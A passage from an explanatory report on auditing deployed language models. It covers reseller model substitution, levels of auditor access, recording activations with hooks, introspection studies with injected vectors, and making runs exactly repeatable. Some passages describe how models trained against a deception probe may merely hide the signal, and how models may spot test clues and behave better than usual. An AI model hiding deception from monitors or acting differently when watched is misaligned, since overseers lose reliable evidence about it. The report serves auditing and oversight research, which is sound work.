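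The clearest signs of substitution come from unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 services that sell access to closed models such as GPT-5 without documenting where their answers come from. Researchers had used these services in 187 papers. Of 24 endpoints from three of the services, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which identifies a model from its answers to selected questions. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4, a much smaller open model. Each of the three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own version.

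Zhang and colleagues do not treat a fingerprint as proof. They checked their methods on endpoints they had set up themselves, some with a deliberately substituted model. The fingerprint test missed 5% of the substitutions, and Gao and colleagues' test missed 18.67%. The results also cover only three services in a market with little oversight, so they give no reason to think established companies replace models this often.

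### Who may hold a copy?

Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Llama and break as many copies as they like. The companies behind many of the most capable models keep their weights secret. They can copy their own models just as easily, but nobody else can. An auditor without the weights has no reference copy to compare with the service. They can check whether the service has changed since last month, but not whether it was running the model the company claimed in the first place.

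*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts the access an auditor may have into several levels, whose names come from software testing.

| Access | What the auditor can do | Can the auditor take a copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and see outputs | No |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as token probabilities or certain activations | No |
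| De facto white-box | Run any test on the model, including fine-tuning, but only through the developer's system | No |
| White-box | Use the weights, activations and everything else in the model without restriction | Yes |

Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers source code, training data, documentation and details of how the company deploys the model. An auditor with the complete weights could still need this access to learn about a system prompt or a filter. Black-box access may reach the whole product, including its filters, but Casper and colleagues point out that it does not let the auditor study the filters separately from the model.

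At the start of 2026, outside evaluators of closed models mostly had the lowest level of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies often limited them to black-box access and gave them days rather than weeks. Two organisations that tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week. Access had improved in that some evaluators could now read the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also calls grey-box and white-box access "currently highly limited" and says third-party access depends on the developer's discretion.

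The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to make it more precise. In their reading, black-box access with minimal information already meets the code's standard of "best practice", while white-box access with comprehensive information counts as one of its "more innovative" methods.

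Companies have reason to guard their weight files, since they cannot take back a leaked one. With de facto white-box access, the developer makes a copy of the model on its own computers, and the auditor can delete weights or run other destructive tests there, such as retraining, without taking the file away. The auditor then has to trust that this copy has the same weights as the product. Comparing checksums helps only if the auditor can trust both of them, including the one from the servers that answer customers. Cai and colleagues suggest trusted execution environments as a possible solution. These are protected areas of a processor that can certify what they are running, but providers would have to agree to use them.

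## Can every weight and activation be read without changing the run?

An auditor can use software to read every weight and most activations in a running copy of a network without changing the result. The exceptions are mostly activations that fast code discards before anything can record them. To see those, the auditor may have to run the model with different code.

### What happens when a computer reads a number

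A running model's weights usually sit in DRAM, a type of memory that stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. According to a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, the hardware reads a bit by setting a wire to an intermediate voltage and connecting the capacitor to it. If the bit is a 1, the wire's voltage rises by perhaps a few tens of millivolts, and if it is a 0, the voltage falls slightly. An amplifier detects the change. Connecting the capacitor erases the stored bit, so the circuit writes the detected value back before the read ends.

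The dissection analogy therefore holds for the capacitor, but only until the circuit restores the bit. The circuit has to rewrite every cell about every 10 milliseconds anyway, because the charge leaks. These steps are invisible to the program, which does its arithmetic on a copy of the number, so a weight of 0.5 is still 0.5 afterwards.

Reading memory can sometimes change its contents. *PuDHammer* (2025) describes read disturbance, in which repeatedly reading one row of cells flips bits in neighbouring rows. *ColumnDisturb* (2025) found one form of it in all four of the HBM2 chips tested. HBM2 is a type of stacked DRAM used with AI processors. The cells in those tests went one to four seconds without being refreshed, far longer than normal. Physicists know some of the mechanisms, but *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) notes that these don't explain everything experimenters see.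 An auditor adds little to the risk, because the model's own software reads the same memory much more often. If in doubt, the auditor can recompute the checksum of the weights after the run.

### How a recording hook works

Activations exist only while the model runs, so an auditor has to copy them as they appear. The usual tool is a hook, a small function that runs whenever a chosen part of the network finishes its work. PyTorch, a widely used framework for running neural networks, has hooks built in. In the toy model that scores "barks" and "purrs", a recording would go like this:

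1. The auditor attaches a hook to the part that computes neurons A and B. PyTorch returns a handle for removing it later.
2. The model runs on "dog", and the two neurons produce 1.5 and 0.
3. PyTorch calls the hook and passes it these two numbers.
4. The hook copies them to another place in memory and returns nothing.
5. PyTorch therefore sends the original 1.5 and 0 on to the next part, which computes the usual scores of 3 and 0.75.
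6. The auditor removes the hook.

If the hook instead returns 1.5 and 1 in step 4, PyTorch uses those numbers in place of the originals. This is the same intervention as setting neuron B to 1 by hand, which made the model prefer "purrs" for a dog. The two hooks may differ by a single line of code, so knowing that an auditor used hooks isn't enough to tell whether they only read the activations or also changed them.

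A hook can also change the run without returning anything. PyTorch gives it the actual numbers that the next part of the network will use, and a badly written hook can overwrite them. Older documentation told users not to modify a hook's input or output, but a user pointed out in *Why not modify forward hook output?* that it was possible to do so in place. PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register module forward hook* adds that overwriting the input doesn't affect the part that has just run. But any other part that uses the same input later would get the altered numbers.

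A mistake in the hook can also spoil the recording while leaving the run intact. If the hook saves only the numbers' location in memory instead of copying them, later code may overwrite them, and the auditor will then read numbers from a different step.

### A bitwise test for passive reading

An auditor can check that a hook only reads by running the model on the same input with and without the hook and comparing the logits bit by bit. If the reading was passive, every bit should match. Comparing only the output text could miss a change, since the toy model would output "barks" whether that word's score was 3 or 2.9. A bitwise comparison would detect even a change from 3 to about 3.0000002, the next number above 3 in a common 32-bit format.

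The auditor should first run the model twice without the hook. Some software gives slightly different results from one run to the next, and if the two plain runs disagree, a mismatch with the hook attached doesn't show that the hook changed the run. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) report in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* that some of their reruns did not reproduce their saved activations, even within a tolerance set in advance. Their results also depended on which attention code they used.

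Recording takes time too. On a busy server, the delay may change which requests the software processes together, and that can change the rounding. Running the test on a machine that serves nobody else is safer.

Matching logits show only that a hook didn't change the output for the inputs tested. Suppose a faulty hook subtracts 1 from neuron B's sum before the network replaces negative sums with zero. For "dog", the sum goes from −1 to −2. Both become 0, so the logits match. For "cat", the sum goes from 1 to 0, and the score for "purrs" drops from 3 to 0. An auditor should therefore test many inputs and read the hook's code, which is usually short.

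### Activations that the program never stores

Language models use attention to bring in information from earlier tokens. Many small units, called attention heads, do this in parallel. For each token, a head divides its attention among the tokens it can draw on, in shares that add up to 1. Researchers call these shares attention weights, but they are activations, because they depend on the input.

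According to the documentation for Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many researchers use to run open models, each head in each layer has a table of these shares with a row and a column for every token. A text of 10,000 tokens therefore gives 100 million entries per head. The library returns the tables only if the user asks for them.

Faster code avoids making the full table at all. FlashAttention-2, according to Hugging Face, divides the calculation into small blocks and uses fast memory on the processor chip. Suppose a head rates the relevance of four tokens as 1, 3, 4 and 2, and these tokens contribute the numbers 10, 20, 5 and 30. Simple code divides each rating by their total, 10, and stores the shares 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. It then computes the weighted average:

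0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 15

The faster code might take two tokens at a time. It keeps only 1 × 10 + 3 × 20 = 70 and the sum of the ratings, 4, from the first two. It gets 4 × 5 + 2 × 30 = 80 and a sum of 6 from the other two. Dividing 70 + 80 by 4 + 6 again gives 15. But the code never stores the four shares in memory, so a hook can't copy them.

An auditor can record the numbers that go into the attention calculation and compute the shares separately. This does not change the run, although the recomputed shares may differ in their last digits from those implied by the fast code. The auditor can instead switch the model to "eager" attention, which Hugging Face's *Attention Interface* describes as simple matrix multiplication. This code produces the table, but it adds numbers in a different order and may round them differently, so strictly the auditor is reading a different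 run.

People who serve models and people who study them have reasons to choose different code. *Attention Implementation Override*, part of the documentation for the language-model training library verl, says that FlashAttention-2 typically performs best, while eager attention is better for debugging.

Software doesn't always make the switch obvious. Some fast code can't return attention weights, as a user of the speech recognition model Whisper found in *Help me understand output_attentions & Whisper's attention mechanism options*. That is inconvenient but safe. But gante (2025), a contributor to the Transformers library, proposed that the library fall back to eager attention without a warning when compiling a model. Someone who asked only to read the attention table would unknowingly run different code.

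Asking for attention weights can change more than rounding. Hugging Face's *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True* repaired an error that such requests triggered in the mask, which controls which tokens each token may draw on. Several other model families contained copies of the faulty code and needed the same repair. The programmers also added tests that the fast and eager code gave matching outputs.

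Compilers can hide other activations by fusing several steps into one. Ordinary code might compute neuron B's sum of −1 for "dog", store it, and then replace it with 0. Fused code can compute the sum and replace it in one step, storing only the 0. To see the −1, you have to turn fusion off, so again the model runs on different code.

Some analysis libraries also rewrite a model's weights before anyone looks at them. The TransformerLens library can merge certain scaling steps into neighbouring weights to make the network easier to study. In the toy model, doubling the weights leading into neuron A and halving those leading out of it would leave the scores for "dog" at 3 and 0.75, but neuron A's activation would be 3 instead of 1.5. In a large model, such a rewrite may also change the rounding. An auditor who wants the activations of the deployed weights needs to turn off this rewriting.

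### Methods that do change the network

Passive reading can show that a network contains some information, but not whether the network uses it. Rubin and colleagues demonstrated this by combining passive reading with an intervention. They gave the open model OLMo 3 a list of nine numbered sentences. While the model processed the list, a hook added a vector, a list of numbers, to the activations for every word of one sentence. At a later layer, they recorded the activations without changing them. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify from the recording which sentence's activations they had changed, and they also asked the model which sentence it was.

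Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 11.1% of the time, no better than guessing among nine options. The location was easy to find in the activations, but it did not help the model answer.

Researchers usually have to intervene in a run to learn what a network uses. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a vector to the activations at one of ten positions in a text and asked three smaller open models which position it was. They suspected that one or two attention heads in each model selected the answer. When they replaced those heads' outputs with values from a run without the added vector, the model named the right position less often. When they redirected the heads' attention to another position, the model tended to name that position instead. A recording alone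 could not have shown that these heads affected the answer.

Deleting a component works much the same way, except that nothing replaces it. Steering means adding a vector to push a model's behavior in some direction. All of these interventions last only until the run ends if the researcher makes them through a hook.

Researchers may also study an approximation instead of the network itself. A transcoder, for example, is trained separately to imitate part of a network using features that are easier to interpret. Zou and colleagues warn that these features may not exactly match the original's computation. An auditor who finds something worrying in a transcoder still has to check whether it is in the original model.

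Training a model against a monitor changes the model's weights, even though the monitor itself only reads activations. Suppose a probe flags signs of deception in the activations, and the developer trains the model to avoid being flagged. The training may remove the deception, or it may only shift the activations until the probe no longer detects it. The absence of flags is then much weaker evidence that the model is not deceptive, so an auditor needs to know whether the developer used a monitor's readings in training.

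### Can a network tell that someone is watching?

A passive recording goes to memory that the network doesn't read, so it can't affect the run. The bitwise test can confirm this, because any effect would have to change the logits, and they haven't changed if every bit matches.

A model with tools might get indirect evidence that its run is being recorded. If it can check the time or list the files on its computer, the results may show a delay or a folder of recordings. That evidence would reach the model through its input, like anything else a tool returns. Storing the recordings on a separate machine and giving the model no access to a clock would prevent both.

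The input can also reveal that a conversation is a test, for example by including a well-known exam question, an invented company, or evidence of wrongdoing that is too easy to find. A network may respond to such clues by behaving better than usual. Attaching a hook doesn't cause or solve this problem, but it lets an auditor record ordinary conversations, which contain no such clues.

### Reports of injected vectors

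Adding a vector changes later activations, so a model might be able to report it. Lindsey (2025) tested this on Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To make a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. The vector was added at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer.

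According to the paper's 2026 version, a trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought and named the right concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the network. When no vector was injected, none of the Claude models in commercial use reported an injected thought in 100 trials.

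The wording of the question made a large difference. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injection, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the vector. Lindsey acknowledges that injected vectors never occur in training, so the results may not generalize well to more natural situations.

In another of Lindsey's experiments, the word "bread" appeared as the model's own answer to an unrelated question. When Lindsey asked about it afterwards, the model's replies normally described the word as an accident. When he added a "bread" vector to the activations from before that answer, the replies described the word as intended. An auditor who intervenes and then asks a model to explain its output may get an explanation that the intervention produced.

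Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment with 821 words on two large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But Qwen named the right word at most 13.9% of the time, and Llama at most 12.9%. About three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", whatever the vector was. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without reliably identifying what it is.

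The ability to detect an injection seems to come from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that before this training, Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injection about as often without one as with one. They also suspected that training the model to deny having thoughts had hidden some of this ability. When they removed a pattern of activations linked to refusals from the finished model, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

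Some of the positive answers may occur because the vector makes the model more likely to say yes to anything. Lindsey found no such effect with unrelated questions, but Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, did find it in small open models. Injections raised the logit for "yes" relative to "no", and a general shift towards "yes" explained the entire increase. They note that larger models may not have this problem.

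Lederman and Mahowald's controls gave mixed results. Plain questions showed little bias. But in one setting where Qwen did well on the main task, it also answered yes 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, though it said yes more often to the real question. At many other layers, however, it was just as likely to say that a different model had been the target.

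Asking a model where the vector is avoids the bias towards "yes". In Zou and colleagues' experiment, the models could name one of ten positions or answer "none", and they chose the right position in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing. These figures are somewhat inflated because the experiment used only the 300 concepts that had worked best for each model in earlier trials.

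Finding the position may not require much insight into the network's workings either. By the end of its basic training, OLMo 3 named the altered sentence 89.6% of the time when Rubin and colleagues added the vector at the first layer, but only 37.7% of the time when they added it six layers later. Their probe did well above chance even on an untrained network, so the architecture alone carries some trace of the vector forward, which a trained model could detect.

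Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether models can tell an injection from any other odd situation in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. In some trials, the researchers left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a topic. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injection in these trials too. Even when offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, the models could not reliably separate the two cases. The researchers argue that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity, which would not amount to introspection in a strong sense.

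A general sensitivity to irregularity still complicates auditing. An auditor might steer a model to see how it would behave if it treated a test scenario as real, but the added vector could itself cause the model to register the situation as abnormal. Control runs with unrelated vectors of the same size can help separate the effect of the intended concept from the effect of any disturbance.

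## Can a run be repeated exactly?

A run can be repeated exactly if the software does the same arithmetic in the same order on the same kind of processor. Nearly all commercial services let the order vary because this makes them faster. An auditor who sends such a service the same prompt twice may therefore get different answers from the same weights, even with all deliberate randomness switched off.

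### Why the order of additions matters

Computers store most of a network's numbers in floating point, which resembles scientific notation. The format keeps a fixed number of significant digits and records separately how large the number is. This lets a few bits represent both huge and tiny numbers, but the computer has to round many results.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post that Horace He wrote for the AI company in September 2025, gives an extreme example. A computer that adds the same three numbers in two different orders gets:

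(0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> = 0

0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) = 0.1

In the first line, 10<sup>20</sup> is so large that adding 0.1 doesn't change any digit the format can hold, so the 0.1 is lost before the subtraction. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains.

He also added eight numbers whose true total is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero. Rounding follows fixed rules, so adding the numbers in the same order always gives the same total. A language model adds long lists of numbers, often with thousands of entries, at almost every step, so its results depend slightly on the order its software uses.

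### How other people's requests change the result

Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, calculate on many cores at once. Some GPU programs add the cores' results together in whatever order they finish, which can change the total from run to run. Many engineers used to blame this for differences between repeated runs of a model, but according to Thinking Machines Lab, the forward pass of a language model normally doesn't need such programs. When Horace He multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical down to the last bit.

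He traced most of the variation to batching. Servers process several users' requests together because it is much more efficient, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, called kernels, divide the work differently for different batch sizes. In a large batch, each core can add up a whole list for one request. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each list among several cores and then add their subtotals.

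Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. A single core working from left to right gets 100.4 and rounds it to 100. The same happens with the other two 0.4s, so it ends with 100. If two cores each add half the list, the first gets 100 and the second gets 0.8. Adding these subtotals gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

Most kernels are not batch-invariant, which means that a request's result can depend on how many other requests the server processes with it. A server given the same requests in the same batches would still produce the same outputs, but users can't control who else is using it. So their results vary, even though no information passes from one user's text to another's.

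Batching doesn't explain every case. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, repeatedly ran Qwen3-8B on an NVIDIA H100 GPU with one prompt and no other requests, always taking the highest-scoring token. Three runs of the standard setup, which used the default attention code from NVIDIA's cuDNN library, produced three different texts. In one comparison, a logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step, which reversed the order of two tokens. The logits became bitwise identical after the researchers switched off both this attention code and a reduced-precision number format. They did not identify which operation in the library caused the variation. An auditor should therefore check that a request run alone gives the same result each time on the same machine before attributing differences to batching.

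### How one token redirects the rest of a text

A rounding difference usually changes only the last digits of the logits, and the same token still has the highest logit. If two tokens are nearly tied, the difference can change which one is highest, and every later forward pass then starts from a different text.

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, the setting at which the software always takes the highest-scoring token. The model produced 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, which was "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in the other eight. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

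The first difference in this experiment was harmless, because Queens is part of New York City, but texts rarely match again after they diverge. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a server with changing batches. The two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, and some pairs matched for all 512. Once a single token differed, most pairs had almost no further stretch in common.

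Rounding can also change what a model does. Qi and colleagues report a study of 188 queries from a test of how well models call software functions. Changing the shape of the batch changed the model's function call for two of the queries. That is a small proportion, but an agent may make hundreds of such calls in one task, and each can affect later ones.

Evaluators face the same problem with benchmark scores, which are counts of correct answers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, studied how results vary with batch size, GPU type and how engineers divide a model among GPUs. If changing any of these alters enough answers, the model's score changes even though its weights are the same. A small gap between two models' scores is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluators ran both models on the same setup.

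### Repeating a random choice

Most services pick tokens at random, but this randomness is easier to repeat than the rounding. The "random" numbers come from a formula that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed.

In the toy model, the scores of 3 and 0.75 for "dog" give "barks" a probability of about 90.5%. The software might draw a number between 0 and 1 and choose "barks" if the number is below 0.905. If it draws 0.62, the model writes "barks", and the same seed will produce 0.62 again. A rounding difference would change the choice only if the number drawn were extremely close to 0.905.

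To repeat the choices in a longer text, an auditor needs the sampler state, which consists of the current state of the random-number formula and settings such as the temperature. The server also has to keep each request's random numbers separate. Qi and colleagues describe a system, CoRun, that does this by attaching the random-number state to the request, whatever its place in the batch.

### Vosti's definition and tests

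Other things besides batch size vary on a server. A model first processes the prompt many tokens at a time, which is called prefill. It then writes the answer one token at a time, which is called decoding. The server keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. It may also divide a long prompt into chunks, or reuse cached results when two prompts begin with the same text. Each of these techniques can change the order of additions.

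Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, propose a definition that covers all of them. It holds fixed the weights, the number formats and everything about the hardware and software that affects the arithmetic. A system is then deterministic if any two requests with the same prompt and initial sampler state produce bitwise identical logits, and the same tokens, at every position that both reach. One request may take longer than the other or stop earlier.

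The definition doesn't require correct answers, so an engine that returned only zeros would be deterministic. An auditor who has repeated a run exactly still has to check that the software implements the model properly, because errors caused by a faulty chat template or a bug in the attention code would repeat too.

Qin and colleagues then compared their own engine, Vosti, with the vLLM engine in its default and batch-invariant modes. They counted how many pairs of results had bitwise identical next-token logits.

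| Engine and model | Different batches | Different chunks | Prefill against decoding | Reused cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM default, Llama 3.1 8B | 177 of 296 | 49 of 90 | 53 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM batch-invariant, Llama 3.1 8B | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| vLLM default, Gemma 3 4B | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM batch-invariant, Gemma 3 4B (two versions of the attention code) | 193 and 242 of 296 | 0 and 0 of 90 | 5 and 192 of 384 | 11 and 13 of 14 |
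| Vosti, each model | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

vLLM's batch-invariant mode removed every mismatch on Llama but left many on Gemma, including all 90 in the test that split prompts into chunks of different sizes. The deterministic mode of SGLang, another widely used engine, also failed some comparisons of every kind on Gemma.

Gemma's design is part of the explanation. Some of its layers can use only a limited window of recent tokens. One version of the attention code checks a length limit for the whole batch to determine whether it needs to enforce that window. A long request can therefore cause a short one in the same batch to run through different code, which adds numbers in a different order.

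A mismatch means that at least one bit changed, which happens far more often than a change in the text. Qin and colleagues add that a mismatch need not be a bug, because the developers of these modes may have meant them only for certain uses. But an auditor clearly can't rely on a mode's name, because the same setting can pass every test on one model and fail most of them on another.

Vosti chooses its kernels once, for a particular model and machine, and never switches between them while running. It reuses cached results only after checking that the earlier tokens match exactly. Across seven Llama and Gemma models, all 5,488 comparisons matched.

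Tests can cover only a sample of the possible batches and prompts, so the researchers also wrote proofs that a computer can check. One shows that scheduling and caching don't affect a request's logits if the kernels behave as specified. Another shows that the kernels do the same operations in the same order for a given token, whatever else is in the batch. Both proofs assume that the compiler and the GPU work correctly. They also assume that certain numbers stay finite, which Vosti doesn't check during a run. The engine runs on one GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. That excludes some very large models, such as DeepSeek-V4.

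### What repeatable runs cost

Thinking Machines Lab tested the speed of its method separately on Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than the one that answered the question about Feynman. Generating 1,000 texts of roughly 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with vLLM's default settings. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with better attention code took 42, about 60% longer than the default. The lab had not put much effort into making the method faster.

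On a shared server, one request for a repeatable answer can slow down everyone else's. Gond and colleagues measured a server that produced 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell to about 415 tokens per second.

Their alternative, LLM-42, lets the server generate tokens with its normal fast code and checks them afterwards. The check always processes a group of the same size, so its additions always happen in the same order. If the check produces a different token, LLM-42 discards everything from that point and continues from the last token that matched. Users see only tokens that have passed the check. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and requests that don't require determinism can skip the check.

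BlockLock also protects only selected requests. Its main version gives every request in a batch a row of the same fixed width, padding any unused space, so the kernels process the same shape whichever other requests are present. Qi and colleagues tested this on single GPUs by batching a request with different other requests and comparing its answers in pairs. The text was identical in 52.59% of pairs with ordinary batching and in all pairs with BlockLock.

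When added to vLLM, this version of BlockLock took 5.4% to 6.9% longer than the default mode on average, while vLLM's batch-invariant mode took more than twice as long as the default. But BlockLock's guarantee is narrower, because the batch size must stay the same between runs. Padding can also add a lot of time when prompts vary in length. For one group of four prompts based on real traffic, BlockLock took 43.5% longer than ordinary batching.

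*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes batch-invariant kernels that DeepSeek uses both to train and to run its models. One attention kernel handles each text on a single group of cores, and another spreads a text across several groups when some would otherwise be idle. Both add the numbers in the same order, so the server can switch between them without changing a single bit of the output. The company calls the remaining overhead in decoding "negligible". If independent tests confirm this, developers will have much less reason to leave their services unrepeatable.

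These overheads were measured on different models and machines and against different baselines, so they don't give a reliable ranking. LLM-42 and BlockLock suit an auditor who plans a test in advance and can mark the requests that must be repeatable. They are of little help to someone investigating last month's incident, since nobody knew at the time which request would matter. To support such investigations, the company would have to make every request repeatable.

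Developers may make runs exactly repeatable for their own benefit. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and then learns from how well they score. The software that generates the answers often rounds numbers differently from the software that trains the model on them. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, training without a correction for this mismatch collapsed partway through. When both programs produced bit-for-bit identical results, training went smoothly without the correction.

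### Resending, forced replay and bitwise replay

An investigator who has a log of a conversation can repeat it in three ways, which answer different questions.

| Method | What the investigator does | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Resending the prompt | Gives the model the same prompt and lets it write a new answer | How often the model behaves in a certain way |
| Forced replay | Feeds the recorded answer back in with the prompt | What the model computed at each token, to within rounding, and how likely it was to choose that token |
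| Bitwise replay | Also reproduces every step of the arithmetic and the sampler state | Whether the log matches the claimed setup exactly, and what effect a single change has |

Resending a prompt needs the least access, since anyone who can use the service can do it. If an investigator resends a prompt 200 times and gets a dangerous answer six times, the model gives such answers to that prompt about 3% of the time. But new answers can't show what happened inside the network during the original conversation. The log may also be accurate even if the investigator never gets the recorded answer again, because that answer may have been rare.

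A forced replay keeps the text from diverging. Suppose a log shows that the toy model was given "dog" and wrote "purrs". Resending "dog" would usually produce "barks", so the investigator supplies "purrs" as the recorded answer and looks at the step before it. Neuron A was at 1.5, neuron B was at 0, and "purrs" had a probability of about 9.5%. The odd answer was therefore probably an unlucky draw, with nothing unusual happening in the network. If the probability had been one in a billion, the investigator would have good reason to suspect an error in the log, the weights or the settings.

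The same procedure works for a long answer. The model can process all the recorded tokens together, as it would a prompt, so a forced replay is usually much faster than the original run. The investigator can attach hooks to record activations that nobody saved at the time. The log has to contain every token the model read or wrote, including any hidden reasoning and the results that tools returned.

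The activations in a forced replay may differ slightly from the originals. Qin and colleagues in effect tested forced replay when they compared prefill with decoding, because one engine generated an answer and another then processed the same tokens as a prompt. With Llama in vLLM's default mode, only 53 of the 384 sets of logits matched in every bit.

For many purposes this doesn't matter. If a probe for deception gives a score of 0.93 in the original run and 0.9301 in the replay, the investigator will draw the same conclusion. The difference could matter if a score lies at a threshold. In a mixture-of-experts model, rounding might also change which subnetwork handles a token when the choice is close, and the activations after that could differ considerably. An investigator can estimate the size of the problem by running several forced replays with different batch sizes and measuring how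 much the activations vary.

Bitwise replay allows much stricter checks. A company could save a checksum of the logits at each step, as Qi and colleagues did in some of their tests. An auditor could later repeat the run with the stated weights and software and compare the checksums. A match would be strong evidence that the company had used that setup, if the auditor could trust that the saved checksums were genuine. A mismatch would show that something was different but wouldn't identify the cause.

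Exact repeatability also gives an experimenter a perfect control. Suppose an auditor switches off one neuron and the answer changes at the 400th token. If runs normally vary, the change might be due to rounding, and the auditor needs many runs with and without the neuron to tell. If runs are bitwise repeatable, switching off the neuron must have caused the change, although the top two tokens may have been so nearly tied that many other small changes would have done the same.

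### Is exact repetition impossible in principle?

Image generators provide further evidence that the variation isn't random noise. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same prompt and seed always give the same image, using six models on three types of GPU. When they repeated a run with everything the same, including the other prompts in the batch, every image they checked was identical in every bit.

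With the same prompt and seed, changing only the batch altered nearly every image. When the model Janus-Pro always took the highest-scoring token, the images it made alone and in a batch had an average structural similarity of just 0.229, where 1 means identical. Most of the altered images were as good as the originals, but some were visibly worse, for example when the prompt asked for digits or counters. Large effects are not inevitable, since another model, HiDream-O1, made the same images alone and in a batch in two of its three number formats.

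If a batch determines the rounding, a company could in theory reproduce a run from an ordinary server by recording the whole batch at every step and running it again. The batch would normally include other customers' prompts, but their exact words may not be needed. Gond and colleagues argue that a token's rounding depends on the order of its own additions, regardless of the values of other tokens in the batch. Filler text of the same length might therefore be able to replace the other prompts. This would not always work for mixture-of-experts models, because some of them limit how many tokens each subnetwork can take, so one user's tokens can affect which subnetworks process another's.

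Engineering and cost are therefore the obstacles to exact repetition on one setup. Hatta (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, which argues for making AI systems reproducible. When researchers have found a cause of variation, they have generally been able to remove it by fixing the order of additions or avoiding a particular piece of code. Even the unexplained differences on the H100 disappeared when Qi and colleagues changed the settings.

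Researchers can also return a language model to its earlier state, which they can't do with the mouse that watched the same film ten times. Only the model's caches change during a run, and software can clear them or restore an earlier copy.

Repeating a run on different hardware is much harder. Another type of GPU may add numbers in a different order when it multiplies blocks of them, and the software may choose different kernels for it. Conde and colleagues compared images generated by one model on two types of GPU and found no identical pairs. Changing the GPU had about as much effect as changing the batch, according to a measure of how different two images look.

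Neither Vosti nor BlockLock guarantees identical results across types of GPU, and Vosti doesn't guarantee them across compiler versions either. Dividing a model among a different number of GPUs can also change the output, because the GPUs may combine their results in a different order, although Qin and colleagues cite research on making the outputs agree.

Exact replay on a different chip is still possible in principle. A program could imitate the first chip's arithmetic one addition at a time, if its programmers knew the exact order that chip used. This would probably be far too slow for a large model, and manufacturers may not publish the necessary details. An auditor who expects to need a bitwise replay in several years would do better to make sure that someone keeps a working machine of the same type, with the same software. Without one, the auditor can still run a forced replay on newer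 hardware and measure how much the rounding matters.

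## What must be recorded besides the weights and the prompt?

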